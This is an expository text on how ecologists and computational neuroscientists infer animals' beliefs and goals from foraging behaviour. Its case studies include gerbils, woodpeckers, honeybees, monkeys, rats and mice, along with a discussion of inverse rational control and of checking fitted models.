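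One harvest rate is not enough to separate the three costs. An animal that leaves at 6 joules per second may have costs of 2, 3 and 1, or of 2, 1 and 3. Ecologists therefore compare places or times that differ in only one cost. For example, they might put out two trays with the same seed in the same soil, one under a bush and the other in the open a few metres away. The animal's energy costs and alternatives should be about the same at both. Suppose it leaves the bush tray with 0.8 grams remaining, when its harvest rate is 2 joules per second, and the open tray with 1.4 grams remaining, when its rate is 3.5. This means the animal needs an extra 1.5 joules per second to make up for the extra danger in the open. The comparison does not show how dangerous it finds the bush.

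Brown tried this with four seed-eating rodents in Arizona, two active by day and two by night. He mixed 3 grams of millet into 3 litres of sifted soil in aluminium trays and measured how much millet was left after a day or night of foraging. Footprints in the soil showed which species had visited. The amount left differed consistently between species, between bush and open ground, and between dates and locations.

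*Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment* describes an experiment that directly varied predation risk and food supply. Gerbils foraged in a large outdoor aviary, sometimes with barn owls and sometimes with dishes of extra seed. They left more food in the trays when owls were present, as they should if P had risen. When they had extra seed, they also left more food in the trays and spent less time foraging. Of the four models compared, Brown's fitted best.

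The extra seed raised the value of being elsewhere, but it also changed how the gerbils responded to danger. They responded more strongly to the difference between bush and open ground on the night they were fed, and to owls the next night. Brown's equation can explain this because a joule is worth less to an animal that has eaten well. Suppose a hungry gerbil needs an extra 1 joule per second to accept a certain danger. If feeding it halves the value of each joule, it will need an extra 2 joules per second to accept the same danger. An ecologist who saw only the larger gap between the trays might think that the gerbils had become more certain that an owl was nearby.

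The method therefore measures how much danger affects the animal's decision to leave, not how much danger the animal expects. A kangaroo rat that abandons a tray in the open may expect many owls, or it may have a lot to lose by being caught. Paired-patch tests of how an animal judges food avoid this problem because danger lowers the value of staying by the same amount at both trays.

### Reading a territory from its woodpeckers

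In 1999, Olsson and Holmgren assumed that a forager is Bayesian and asked what an ecologist could then learn about its surroundings from the food it leaves and the time it spends in each patch. They worked out the answer both for a forager maximising intake and for one maximising survival, so that a conclusion would not depend on choosing the right goal.

The seed patches can illustrate the idea. Each row of the table compares a territory with an otherwise identical one.

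| Difference between territories | Food left in a patch | Time spent in a patch | The forager's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches start with twice as much food | More | The same | Higher |
| Patches are closer together | More | Less | Higher |
| Searching is more dangerous | More | Less | Lower |

A forager leaves more food behind when patches are richer, closer together or more dangerous, so the amount left is by itself weak evidence of the cause. Measuring the time spent in each patch as well lets the ecologist distinguish richer patches from closer ones. But closer patches and more dangerous ones have the same effect on both measures, so the ecologist needs to know how well the animal survives or breeds to tell them apart.

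Olsson and colleagues tested these ideas on lesser spotted woodpeckers in southern Sweden. For most of the year these birds eat insect larvae that live inside thin dead branches. The larvae can move only a few millimetres, so any that a bird leaves uneaten stay in place. *Daily foraging routines and feeding effort of a small bird* (Olsson, Wiktander and Nilsson, 2000) describes how the researchers watched a bird forage, cut down the branches it had searched, and X-rayed them to count the remaining larvae. They did this for 35 woodpeckers between 1993 and 1996, with at least two branches for each bird.

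In the field test, published in 1999, the woodpeckers left more food in branches where they had spent longer. Theory predicts this relation for a Bayesian forager eating clumped food. It is hard to explain with simpler accounts, since searching a given branch for longer must leave less food in it. Leftovers, patch time and breeding success together also indicated that territories differed mainly in how much food they held. Birds with more food laid their eggs earlier.

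The ecologists assume that the birds are Bayesian in order to learn about the birds' territories, so they can't also use breeding success as proof that the birds are Bayesian. The evidence about belief comes from the relation between how long a bird stays in a patch and how much food it leaves there. The ecologists could also check part of their interpretation independently by counting the larvae in a branch and observing when a bird lays its eggs.

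Olsson and colleagues then used the leftovers to study how the birds' needs changed during the day. Woodpeckers with more food spent less time feeding, and at any given level of food they fed less in the morning than in the afternoon. A small bird with a predictable food supply has good reason to delay feeding, because fat makes it slower to escape a hawk and it needs the reserves only at night. In spring, the woodpeckers also did most of their nest digging in the morning.

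In 1996, moth larvae became abundant on birches and alders. The woodpeckers then left much more food behind than before in the mornings, but about as much as usual in the afternoons. (The difference between mornings and afternoons fell just short of statistical significance.) The amount of food in the trees cannot have changed that much by noon. Olsson and colleagues conclude that the birds had more valuable alternatives in the morning, which in Brown's equation means a higher missed opportunity cost. An observer who assumed a constant goal would have had to infer that the woodpeckers expected less food elsewhere in the wood each afternoon than they had that morning.

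### Honeybees that leave with room to spare

Honeybees often fly home from a good source of nectar with their crops, the sacs they carry it in, only partly full. If the source is not running out, this seems wasteful, because the bee has already made the trip and could carry more. The bee might falsely believe that the flowers are about to run dry, or it might not be trying to deliver nectar as fast as possible.

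Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, gave bees no real reason to expect the food to run out. They trained 12 bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution and was full again by the time the bee returned to it. A sliding cover made each bee fly for a set time before it could land on the next flower. The average time ranged from about 4 seconds for one bee to 50 for another. A bee needed about 55 flower visits to fill its crop.

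The researchers compared two currencies. If E is the energy in the nectar, C the energy spent on a trip and T the time it takes, then

rate = (E − C) / T

efficiency = (E − C) / C

The weight of the nectar makes flight more expensive, by an estimated 1% for every extra milligram. A bee flying between flowers with a heavy load therefore pays more for each new drop. Entering the bees' average times into the model, with 20 seconds between flowers, gives these results:

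| | Returns after 19 flowers | Returns after 55 flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Net energy delivered per second | 0.20 joules | 0.25 joules |
| Net energy delivered per joule spent | 9.9 joules | 8.7 joules |

A bee that maximises its rate should fill its crop, while one that maximises its efficiency should go home after 19 flowers. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues calculated a separate prediction for each bee. The loads matched the efficiency model and were far smaller than the rate model predicted. The efficiency model still fitted better when the researchers doubled or halved their estimates of the energy used in flight and other quantities.

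The efficiency model did not match the bees' behaviour perfectly, as they visited only about two thirds of a flower more for every extra flower it predicted. They had little to gain from greater precision, because in the 20-second example a bee that returned after anywhere from 10 to 30 flowers would lose at most about 5% of its efficiency. The evidence against rate maximisation is stronger, since a bee that returned after 19 flowers gave up nearly a fifth of its delivery rate.

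Schmid-Hempel and colleagues also suggested why bees might save energy instead of time. A worker's ability to fly seems to wear out with use, so each joule it spends in flight shortens its working life. If a worker can spend 1,000 joules before it wears out, it will deliver about 9,900 joules to the hive by making short trips and 8,700 by filling its crop. Like the knot with a full gizzard, the bee is limited by something other than time. A companion study, *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel, 1986), extended the analysis to longer journeys and different flows of nectar.

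Later measurements cast doubt on this account. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that when bees fed freely at an automatic feeder, their metabolic rate rose by 18% and their final load by 25% each time the flow of sugar doubled. But bees carrying the same weight used more energy when the flow was higher, so the weight of the load did not determine their energy use. The study suggests that a richer source makes the bees work harder, and that they return early to exchange information with the rest of the hive.

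This criticism is serious because the efficiency model depends on heavier loads taking more energy to carry. If they don't, each extra flower spreads the energy used on the journey over more nectar, and the most efficient bee is one that fills its crop. The bees may still be saving energy for some other reason, but a good fit to 12 bees' loads does not show that they are. Under either explanation, the bees could be right about the flowers.

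### Monkeys that misjudge the wait

The bees seemed to be wrong about the world, but they could have been pursuing a different goal. Researchers found the opposite with monkeys, whose apparent goal may have come from a mistaken belief about the world.

In a standard test of patience, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The experimenter adjusts the delay after the reward so that every trial lasts equally long. An animal maximising its long-run reward should therefore always take the larger one. Animals often take the smaller one, and researchers have usually concluded that these animals discount the future, meaning that they value a reward less the longer they must wait for it.

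Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2013 that monkeys want the most reward per unit of time but underestimate the delay after each reward. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes their experiment. In the standard version, each trial lasted six seconds in total. In another version, the delay after the reward was the same whichever option the monkey chose, and the researchers varied it between 0 and 10 seconds. They fitted a model in which monkeys maximise their long-term rate of reward and the perceived length of this delay is a free parameter. In both versions, the fitted delay was shorter than the real one.

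For example, suppose a monkey can choose between two drops of juice after one second, followed by a five-second delay, and three drops after four seconds, followed by a two-second delay. The larger reward gives 0.5 drops a second and the smaller one 0.33. If the delay after the juice feels a quarter as long as it is, the trial with the larger reward seems to last 4.5 seconds and the other 2.25. The larger reward then seems to give 0.67 drops a second and the smaller one 0.89, so a monkey trying to maximise its juice rate will choose the smaller one.

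Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, show how closely this mistake can resemble impatience. If a fixed delay D follows every reward, an animal that maximises its long-term rate should choose the option with the largest value of

reward / (D + wait)

Psychologists often describe impatience with a hyperbolic discounting formula, reward / (1 + k × wait), where a higher k means less patience. This formula and the rate formula rank options identically if k = 1/D. With a real delay D of five seconds, a perfect rate maximiser will seem to have a k of 0.2. If the delay feels to the monkey like 1.25 seconds, k will seem to be 0.8, and the monkey will look four times as impatient although its goal has not changed.

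Both accounts predict the same choices, so a good fit does not show which is right. Changing what the animal notices is more informative. Researchers have found that animals become more willing to wait for the larger reward if a signal shows how long the later delay is, or if a small reward marks its end. Making a delay easier to notice should not affect an animal that only prefers its rewards early.

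The underestimate could be sensible. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* presents a model in which precise timing takes effort, so an animal times an interval carefully only when its actions can affect what happens. The animal cannot affect anything during the delay after the reward, so it pays less attention to that delay and underestimates it.

Monkeys also show more patience in tasks closer to natural foraging. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, four rhesus monkeys discounted delayed rewards steeply in the standard test but were much more patient when they had to decide when to leave a patch. A monkey's patience in one task on a given day did not predict its patience in the other. If the standard test measured a stable preference, patience in the two tasks should have been related.

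### Rats that stay too long

Animals in patch experiments usually stay longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem. A simple explanation is that they are too pessimistic about what they will find elsewhere. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) tested several other explanations in a series of experiments on the same eight rats.

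Rats pressed a lever for sugar water, and each press yielded less than the one before. To leave, they poked their noses into a port, waited through a delay that stood in for travel, and then found a fresh patch at a different lever. They adjusted in the right direction, staying longer when patches started with more, when travel took 30 seconds instead of 10, and when the reward ran down slowly. But they stayed too long throughout, taking an average of 3.4 too many harvests from each patch in the experiment that varied travel time.

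Rats might stay too long because they dislike leaving a reward that is still on offer, because doubling a reward less than doubles its value to them, because they misjudge delays, or because they discount later rewards. Kane and colleagues made two changes that left the rate of reward unchanged, so a rat that maximises its long-term rate should ignore both. One change doubled every reward and every delay, and the other moved three seconds of delay from after the reward to before it.

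| Explanation | Rewards and delays doubled | Delay moved to before the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of leaving | No change | No change |
| Larger rewards worth proportionally less | Stay longer | No change |
| Misjudged delays | Stay longer | Leave earlier |
| Discounting | Stay longer | Leave earlier |
| What the rats did | Stayed 1.9 harvests longer | Left 2.3 harvests earlier |

The results show that neither of the first two explanations is enough on its own. To separate the other two, Kane and colleagues gave a new group of eight rats a delay of either 3 or 12 seconds after each reward. The rats left sooner when the delay was longer, as they should, so they had noticed the delay. They did not overstay any more than before, which Kane and colleagues take as evidence that the rats were not underestimating the delay.

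That last result is less decisive than it seems, because Kane and colleagues also expected discounting to produce more overstaying with the longer delay. The better evidence for discounting comes from fitting all the explanations to all the experiments. The best model adds together two kinds of discounting, one steep and one shallow:

value = reward × [w × e^(−βt) + (1 − w) × e^(−δt)]

Here t is the time until the reward, β and δ are the two discount rates, and w is the weight on the first. The next harvest in the present patch comes sooner than the first harvest in a new one, so a rat that discounts steeply will keep pressing. Kane and colleagues then gave the second group of rats a standard test of patience. For three of the eight, a model fitted to their foraging predicted their choices in this test better than a model fitted to other choices from the test. The model fitted to foraging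 always predicted foraging better than the one fitted to the test. The two kinds of behaviour seem to be related in rats, but one set of parameters doesn't describe both equally well.

If this account is right, an ecologist who saw these rats overstay should not conclude that they had underestimated the next patch. However, a discount rate may partly reflect a belief about the future. If an animal expects a 5% chance each second that a promised reward will disappear, it should value a reward t seconds away in proportion to roughly e^(−0.05t), which is the formula for ordinary discounting. A rat that has come to expect interruptions might therefore choose earlier rewards even if it has no preference for getting them early. The rats in Kane and colleagues' experiments did not maximise their long-term rate of reward as an observer would calculate it, but the experiments do not establish whether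 this was because of what the rats wanted or what they expected to go wrong.

### Sensitivity to variance

Many animals respond to how variable a reward is as well as to its average size. In the usual experiment, one option always gives the same amount, and the other is equally likely to give a higher or lower amount, with the same average. Valone cites a review of 59 papers on birds, bees, mammals, fishes and a wasp, covering more than two dozen species in all. All but two species, both bees, showed a preference in at least one study, and most preferred the constant option. Valone treats sensitivity to variance as a foundation for probabilistic reasoning, because an animal must be able to tell distributions apart before it can use them as priors.

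An animal's currency, the quantity it is maximising, can also make it prefer constant or variable food sources. Suppose a small bird can choose between a site that always provides 10 seeds and one that provides 5 or 15 with equal probability. If it needs 8 seeds to survive the night, it will always survive at the constant site but only half the time at the variable one. If it needs 12, it can survive only by choosing the variable site. Even a bird with perfect knowledge of both sites should therefore avoid variance when it needs 8 seeds and seek it when it needs 12. In small seed-eating birds, shrews and hummingbirds, the response to variance seems to depend on whether the animal is likely to meet its energy needs.

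Among Siberian jays, breeding adults tended to choose the variable option, while non-breeders avoided it. The two groups probably differed in their needs rather than in how well they understood probability, but nobody can tell from the choices alone.

An animal also doesn't need to understand probability to avoid variance. Suppose it keeps a running average of the rewards from each option and usually picks the option with the higher average. A few low rewards in a row lower its estimate of the variable option, so it stops trying that option and never discovers that it was unlucky. If a run of high rewards raises the estimate too far, the animal keeps choosing the option and the estimate falls again. Over time, the animal comes to favour the constant reward without storing anything about variance.

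These experiments show that the spread of rewards affects behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether animals represent that spread or reason with it. Indifference is also hard to interpret, because a bee that treats two options alike may not have noticed that one was variable, or may have noticed but had no reason to prefer either.

### Can a currency rescue any theory?

A sceptic might object that the Bayesian account is impossible to refute if ecologists can pick a new currency whenever an animal fails a test. They could say that bees that return early are saving energy, and that rats that stay late are discounting the future. The complete class theorem supports this objection, because it implies that almost any efficient behaviour is optimal for some combination of prior and goal.

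The usual defence is to measure the currency separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For the knots, the predicted threshold of 0.17 depends on how fast a bird can digest its prey and how much energy it spends, and ecologists don't have to infer either from when it leaves a patch. If the birds had left at 0.25, van Gils and colleagues could not have assumed a different gizzard size to explain the result. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues likewise took the energy used in flight from earlier physiological work, so new measurements could count against their account. It lost support when another researcher found that load did not determine how much energy flight used.

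An ecologist can also use the currency to predict something new. The gerbil experiment did this by adding owls and seed and comparing four models of how the animals should respond. The rats' discount rates meet this standard less well, because Kane and colleagues estimated them from the same kind of behaviour that the rates explain, and the rates applied only partly to a new task.

Measuring the currency well makes a match between belief and behaviour more informative, because an error can no longer be excused by assuming a different currency. It still does not prove that the animal's beliefs are correct. An experimenter could take the test further by feeding the knots shellfish without shells, which should pass through the gizzard much faster. If digestion no longer limited them, the knots should switch from maximising the foraging gain ratio to maximising their net rate of intake. Their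 threshold should then move by an amount the experimenter can calculate beforehand from the costs of searching and travelling, while the Bayesian rule should still give the same departure rate in rich and poor patches.

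## Fitting beliefs and goals together

Van Gils and colleagues first worked out how the red knots judged a patch, and then what the birds were maximising. With a long enough record of an animal's actions, researchers can instead try to estimate its beliefs and goals together, by searching for the combination that makes those actions most probable.

Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) gave an early general account of this approach in *Observing the Observer (I)*. They described a subject with a perceptual model, which turns sensory input into a posterior, and a response model, which uses a loss function to turn the posterior into an action. They knew from the complete class theorem that every admissible decision rule can be explained by at least one pairing of beliefs and losses, and from game theory that many pairings can explain the same behaviour. They therefore proposed that researchers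 put their own priors on the unknown quantities, so that implausible values count for less. This can produce a single answer, but the answer depends partly on what the researchers already found plausible.

### Inverse rational control

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed a version for animals that make long sequences of decisions. They call an animal rational if it acts optimally under its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. They assume the animal knows how the task is structured but may be wrong about quantities such as how often food appears.

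The researcher starts by writing the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a description of how the world changes, what the animal can observe of it, and what each action gains or costs. Some of the numbers in it are unknown, because they describe what the animal assumes and what it wants. For any candidate set of numbers, the researcher can calculate what the animal would believe after each observation and how much reward it should expect from each action, counting future rewards as well. If Q(b, a) is the expected reward from action a when the animal's belief is b, the probability that it chooses a is proportional to

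e^(Q(b, a)/τ)

where τ measures how random its choices are. The researcher then works out how probable the recorded actions are under that candidate, and adjusts the numbers until no small change makes the actions more probable.

Xaq Pitkow described the idea in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2021), *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*. The researchers give the animal's task to a family of artificial agents, each following the best policy for a different world, and see which one behaves most like the animal.

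### Two boxes and a button

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager whose beliefs and penalties they had chosen. It moved between two boxes in which food appeared and disappeared at random. Each box showed one of five colours, which gave an unreliable clue to whether it held food. The forager pressed a button to open a box, with a penalty of 0.3 of a reward for each press and 0.2 for each step of travel. They gave the forager mistaken beliefs about how the boxes worked.

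| Chance per time step | True value | What the forager assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 15% | 20% |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Food appears in box 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 4% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps of behaviour to recover numbers close to the forager's own. The remaining errors partly offset each other, because the estimates gave the forager a more optimistic view of the food supply but also a higher penalty for pressing the button. They then built a second forager from these estimates. It chose each action about as often as the first, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between presses. This similarity is reassuring about the fit, but it also means that foragers with somewhat different beliefs and penalties can be hard to tell apart.

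A simplified version of the task shows how bad this can get. Suppose there are no colours, and an animal opens a box as soon as the chance of food exceeds the cost of pressing. Opening a box empties it. If food appears with probability γ per step and disappears with probability ε, the chance that the box holds food t steps later is

[γ / (γ + ε)] × [1 − (1 − γ − ε)^t]

| Steps since opening | Box 1, true rates | Box 1, mistaken rates | Box 2, true rates | Box 2, mistaken rates |
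|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 19% | 27% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 | 44% | 51% | 32% | 42% |

An animal that knows the true rates and has a pressing cost of 0.3 will open box 1 after three steps and box 2 after four. So will an animal that believes the mistaken rates and has a pressing cost of 0.4. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two animals.

The colours help to tell the two animals apart. Suppose both return to box 1 after ten steps away and see a colour that is four times as probable when the box is empty. The first animal's estimate falls from 67% to 34%, which is still above its cost, so it opens the box. The second's falls from 65% to 32%, which is below its cost, so it waits. A researcher can distinguish them only if the record contains enough moments when they would act differently.

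Wu, Kwon and colleagues later added simulated brain activity to the analysis in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020). Working only with simulated foragers, they recovered each forager's internal model and rewards and traced how its neurons represented the task.

### Catching fireflies

Animals outside the laboratory rarely choose from a short list of actions, and calculating the best policy separately for each candidate model soon becomes impractical. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) trained a neural network on many versions of a task. The network takes a candidate model's parameters as input, so the researchers can get a nearly optimal policy for any candidate.

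Their task was to steer through a virtual world to a "firefly", a target that flashed briefly on the ground. There were no landmarks, so the agent had to track its position from the apparent motion of the ground. In a paper of the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) also accounted for the fact that a researcher can't know exactly what an animal saw, because its senses add noise. They sampled many possible sets of observations that could have led to the recorded path and averaged over them. Using 500 trials, they closely recovered a simulated agent's parameters.

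In the conference abstract *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, Chen (2022) used inverse rational control to fit the behaviour of monkeys doing the same task with a joystick. The fitted model reproduced the behaviour well. It implied that when the joystick behaves unexpectedly, a monkey changes how much weight it gives to what it sees, and that it values targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. However, a monkey might neglect side targets because it expects to miss them, rather than because it values them less. We can't check the fitted beliefs and values against the monkey's true ones, as we could with a simulated monkey.

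Work on people shows how imprecise the individual estimates can be. *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model to the behaviour of 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people on the firefly task. For any one parameter, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Considering all the parameters together, including how their errors were correlated, separated the groups better. A biologist who treats a single number from such a fit as the animal's belief may be ignoring most of this uncertainty.

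Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024) returned to foraging in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, with a real monkey that moved among three food boxes. They assumed that the monkey had already learned how the boxes worked, so its belief about each box behaved much like a timer that ran at a speed set by the box's quality. In an initial analysis that allowed for three policies, they found that the monkey's strategy changed over time. Their assumption meant that they could not have discovered a false belief about how the boxes worked. But a method that assumes one fixed strategy could wrongly attribute a change of strategy to a strange belief.

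### When researchers take the animal's knowledge for granted

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older and simpler method, estimates only the rewards that would explain the animal's behaviour. The researcher supplies the rules of the task and assumes that the animal knows them. Inverse optimal control, as Kwon and colleagues use the term, takes the rewards as known and estimates the animal's model of the world. Daptardar and colleagues warn that estimating the rewards and the model together has no unique solution unless the researcher restricts the possible models enough.

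*NeuRL* (2022) applies inverse reinforcement learning to rats that had to hold down a lever until they felt a vibration on the paw. The researchers inferred a reward function from the rats' behaviour, then trained a second function to predict that reward from brain activity. Whether the "reward" is really a reward may not matter for their purpose of decoding behaviour from neurons, but it matters a great deal to someone studying beliefs. If a rat let go early because it expected the vibration sooner than it came, a researcher who assumed the rat knew the timing would conclude that it disliked holding the lever.

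A more recent method allows the rewards to change. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes testing it on simulated tasks with known rewards, then applying it to mice in a maze and mice moving freely. The researchers could calculate the rewards only where the animal had a limited set of possible positions and actions. Letting rewards vary is sensible, since a mouse that has just drunk wants water less. But a mouse also learns its way around a maze, and it may start to visit a corridor more often because it has discovered where the corridor leads. In a model where the mouse has perfect knowledge from the start, this learning will appear as an increase in the corridor's reward.

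### Mice and a new object

The most complete recent attempt to fit both beliefs and goals to real animals is *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025), which reanalysed an experiment by Akiti and colleagues. In that experiment, 26 mice each explored a familiar arena with a new object near one corner. The object was harmless and offered no reward.

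At first, all the mice approached the object cautiously, always keeping the nose closer to it than the tail. Some later approached with the tail exposed, which Akiti and colleagues took as a sign of confidence. Shen and Dayan sorted the mice into three groups.

| Group | Mice | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Became confident, spent a lot of time at the object, then less |
| Intermediate | 5 | Became confident, with no later decline |
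| Timid | 9 | Stayed cautious throughout, but kept coming back |

In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse is drawn to the object by a store of curiosity, which runs down as it explores and slowly refills. It also behaves as if a predator might detect it, and the longer it stays, the greater the danger. A visit lasts two, three or four steps. If θ₂ is the chance of detection by the second step and θ₃ is the extra chance at the third, the probability of detection during a three-step visit is

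1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)

The mouse has a prior for each θ and revises it after every safe visit. How fast it learns depends on how firmly it holds the prior. Suppose two mice both start with θ₂ at 25% and θ₃ at 20%, so that a three-step visit carries a 40% risk. The first treats its estimate of θ₂ as if it came from four earlier visits, and the second as if it came from 40. After ten safe two-step visits, the first mouse's θ₂ falls to 7% and the risk of a three-step visit to 26%. The second mouse's θ₂ falls only to 20%, and the risk to 36%. Safe short visits can therefore encourage the first mouse to try longer ones, although it has learned nothing directly about the third step.

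This explains how a mouse could stay timid in a safe place. Its visits are too short and its prior too firm to learn much, and its curiosity fades before it discovers that the object is harmless. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. Their model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, since nothing bad ever happens to them, but Akiti and colleagues' experiment was too short to show whether they do.

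### Pessimism or risk aversion

The mice in the model can also differ in their attitude to risk. Shen and Dayan measure this by conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. A mouse with α = 1 considers the average of all outcomes, while one with α = 0.5 considers only the average of the worst half.

Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of harm, worth −10, and a 90% chance of a gain worth 2. The average is 0.8, so a risk-neutral mouse should go. A mouse with α = 0.5 considers only the worst half of the outcomes, made up of the 10% chance of harm and a 40% chance of gain. These average −0.4, so it should stay away. A risk-neutral mouse that believed the chance of harm was 20% would also value the visit at −0.4. In this example, halving α from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the believed chance of harm.

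Shen and Dayan found this trade-off in the real data. The timid mice had lower fitted values of α than the brave ones, along with firmer priors and a greater expectation of danger on long visits. But the model could fit each mouse's behaviour about as well with more risk aversion and a less pessimistic prior, or the reverse, so the fits could not establish whether a given mouse was timid because of its risk aversion or its prior.

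Shen and Dayan could fit the full range of behaviour just as well with risk-neutral mice that differed in their priors. They could not do so with mice that shared one prior and differed only in risk aversion (α), because risk aversion could not reproduce the differences in how expected danger grew with the length of a visit. In this model, then, explaining the behaviour requires differences in belief but not in risk aversion. This conclusion is weakened by the fact that each mouse has six numbers for its prior and only one for its risk aversion. The model has nine adjustable numbers in all, and Shen and Dayan fitted them to just four or five summary figures per mouse, such as the time at which it became confident.

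More hours with the same object might not help either. Suppose mouse A thinks the chance of harm is 10% and has α = 0.5, while mouse B thinks it is 20% and is risk-neutral. Each mouse gives its prior as much weight as it would give ten earlier visits.

| Experience | What A believes | What A acts on | What B believes and acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 safe visits | 5% | 10% | 10% |
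| 40 safe visits | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 90 visits, harm on 9 | 10% | 20% | 11% |

The two mice act identically at every stage of learning as long as every visit is safe. If there is a real danger, both learn that its probability is about 10%, but A continues to act as if it were twice that.

Shen and Dayan point out that risk aversion still affects behaviour after an animal has finished learning, and suggest that a well-chosen series of environments might reveal it. They also mention forced exposure, which would make a mouse learn the true danger sooner. Based on the table, an experimenter could combine the two by giving every mouse long experience of an object that delivers a mild puff of air on a fixed share of visits, then changing the share and repeating. Differences between mice would point to the prior if they faded with experience and to the goal if they lasted. The experiment would not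 isolate risk aversion, because a mouse that found air puffs more unpleasant would also stay cautious.

### Pessimistic rats

The same ambiguity affects a popular way of studying mood in animals. In the original version, which Harding and colleagues published in 2004, an animal learns to make one response to get food when it hears one tone, and a different response to avoid a burst of white noise when it hears another. The experimenters then play tones between the two. They count the animal as optimistic if it responds as if food were coming and pessimistic if it responds as if noise were coming.

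Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues combined 71 such studies of 22 species in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*. Animals in better conditions, such as enriched housing or no added stress, gave more optimistic responses. The difference was small on average (0.2 standard deviations) and varied widely between studies. It was larger when animals chose between two active responses (0.43) than when they either responded or held back (0.15). Only about a quarter of the results came from experiments reported to be blind, in which the people running the trials did not know how each animal had been treated.

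Lagisz and colleagues mention that mood might act as a Bayesian prior. An animal that has recently had bad experiences has some reason to expect the next uncertain event to turn out badly too. But they also note that the outcomes may not matter equally to the animal. A rat that fears a shock much more than it wants a food pellet may avoid the risk whenever there is any doubt.

Let F be the value of the food, N the harm from the noise, o the rat's prior odds that a tone means food, and L the likelihood ratio in favour of food from the sound of the tone. As with the hare, the rat should respond for food when

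L > N / (oF)

Suppose a contented rat has even prior odds and cares equally about the food and the noise, so it responds for food when L is above 1. Stress could raise this threshold to 2 by halving the rat's prior odds, by doubling the harm it suffers from the noise, or by reducing its appetite so that food is worth half as much.

Using more tones won't distinguish these explanations, because each explanation shifts the threshold by the same amount. An experimenter could instead measure separately how hard stressed and unstressed rats will work to get the food and to escape the noise. If the two groups work equally hard, a difference in values becomes a less likely explanation. The experimenter could also follow the middle tone with food on half its trials and noise on the other half until both groups learn the odds. The difference in their behaviour should then fade if it came from their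 priors, but remain if it came from their values. Most studies leave the ambiguous tones without consequences, and Lagisz and colleagues' estimate for the studies that don't is too uncertain to show whether their results differ from the rest.

### Checking a fitted model

Researchers should first test whether the method can recover the beliefs and goals of simulated agents when these are already known, as Wu, Daptardar and Kwon and their colleagues did. They need to simulate as much data as the real animal will provide and include the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, such as mouse A and mouse B. But simulated agents follow the model by design, so successful recovery shows only that the method works if the animal is the kind of agent the researchers have assumed.

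Simulating agents that break the assumptions is therefore worthwhile. For example, an animal might have a fixed habit of opening box 1 after three steps and box 2 after four, with no beliefs about how often food appears. Inverse rational control would still assign it such beliefs, along with a cost of pressing, and in the version without colours the fit would be perfect.

Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a harder test, if the researchers keep the fitted numbers fixed. Suppose they halve the amount of food in each box, so that the effort of pressing becomes equivalent to 0.6 of a reward for the animal with correct beliefs and 0.8 for the one with mistaken beliefs. The first animal should wait eight steps before opening box 1, while the second should never open it, because it thinks the chance of food can't rise above 67%. The animal with the habit should carry on as before, at least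 until it learns to adjust.

Shen and Dayan had data that might have allowed a test of this kind. Akiti and colleagues also gave nine other mice a familiar object, and eight of them behaved like brave mice. Shen and Dayan fitted the model to these mice afresh instead of predicting their behaviour. The new fits gave lower expectations of danger than in the brave mice that met an unfamiliar object, as expected, but also lower risk aversion. This is surprising if risk aversion is a lasting trait, since familiarity with the object should have changed only the mice's beliefs. Because the model can explain the same behaviour by lowering either one, Shen and Dayan could not tell whether the difference in risk aversion was real.

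Researchers also have to test non-Bayesian models fairly on the same data. Daunizeau and colleagues recommend comparing models by their evidence, a measure of fit that penalises unnecessary complexity. For the mice with the new object, Akiti and colleagues had already proposed a rival account in which a mouse learns directly how threatening the object is, without planning ahead or representing probabilities, and timid mice start with a higher threat value. Shen and Dayan argue that their model explains more of the behaviour, including how long visits last and why timid mice keep returning. But it fails in places. For example, it cannot account for the few mice whose visits became shorter. When the International Brain Laboratory's researchers compared several models of mice turning a wheel, a model based on an average of each mouse's own recent choices did better than the Bayesian observer.

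Without such comparisons, a good fit is weak evidence that an animal is rational. Inverse rational control assumes that the animal is rational and explains every apparent mistake by a false belief or an unusual cost. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that the best-fitting policy is rational by construction, and that with real data the fit does not imply that the animal belongs to the family of agents they considered. Researchers who assume that a monkey is rational in order to infer its goal can't then cite its pursuit of that goal as evidence that it is rational. The evidence has to come from a test that the fitted model could have failed, such as matching a cost that the researchers measured in another task or predicting a choice before the monkey made it.
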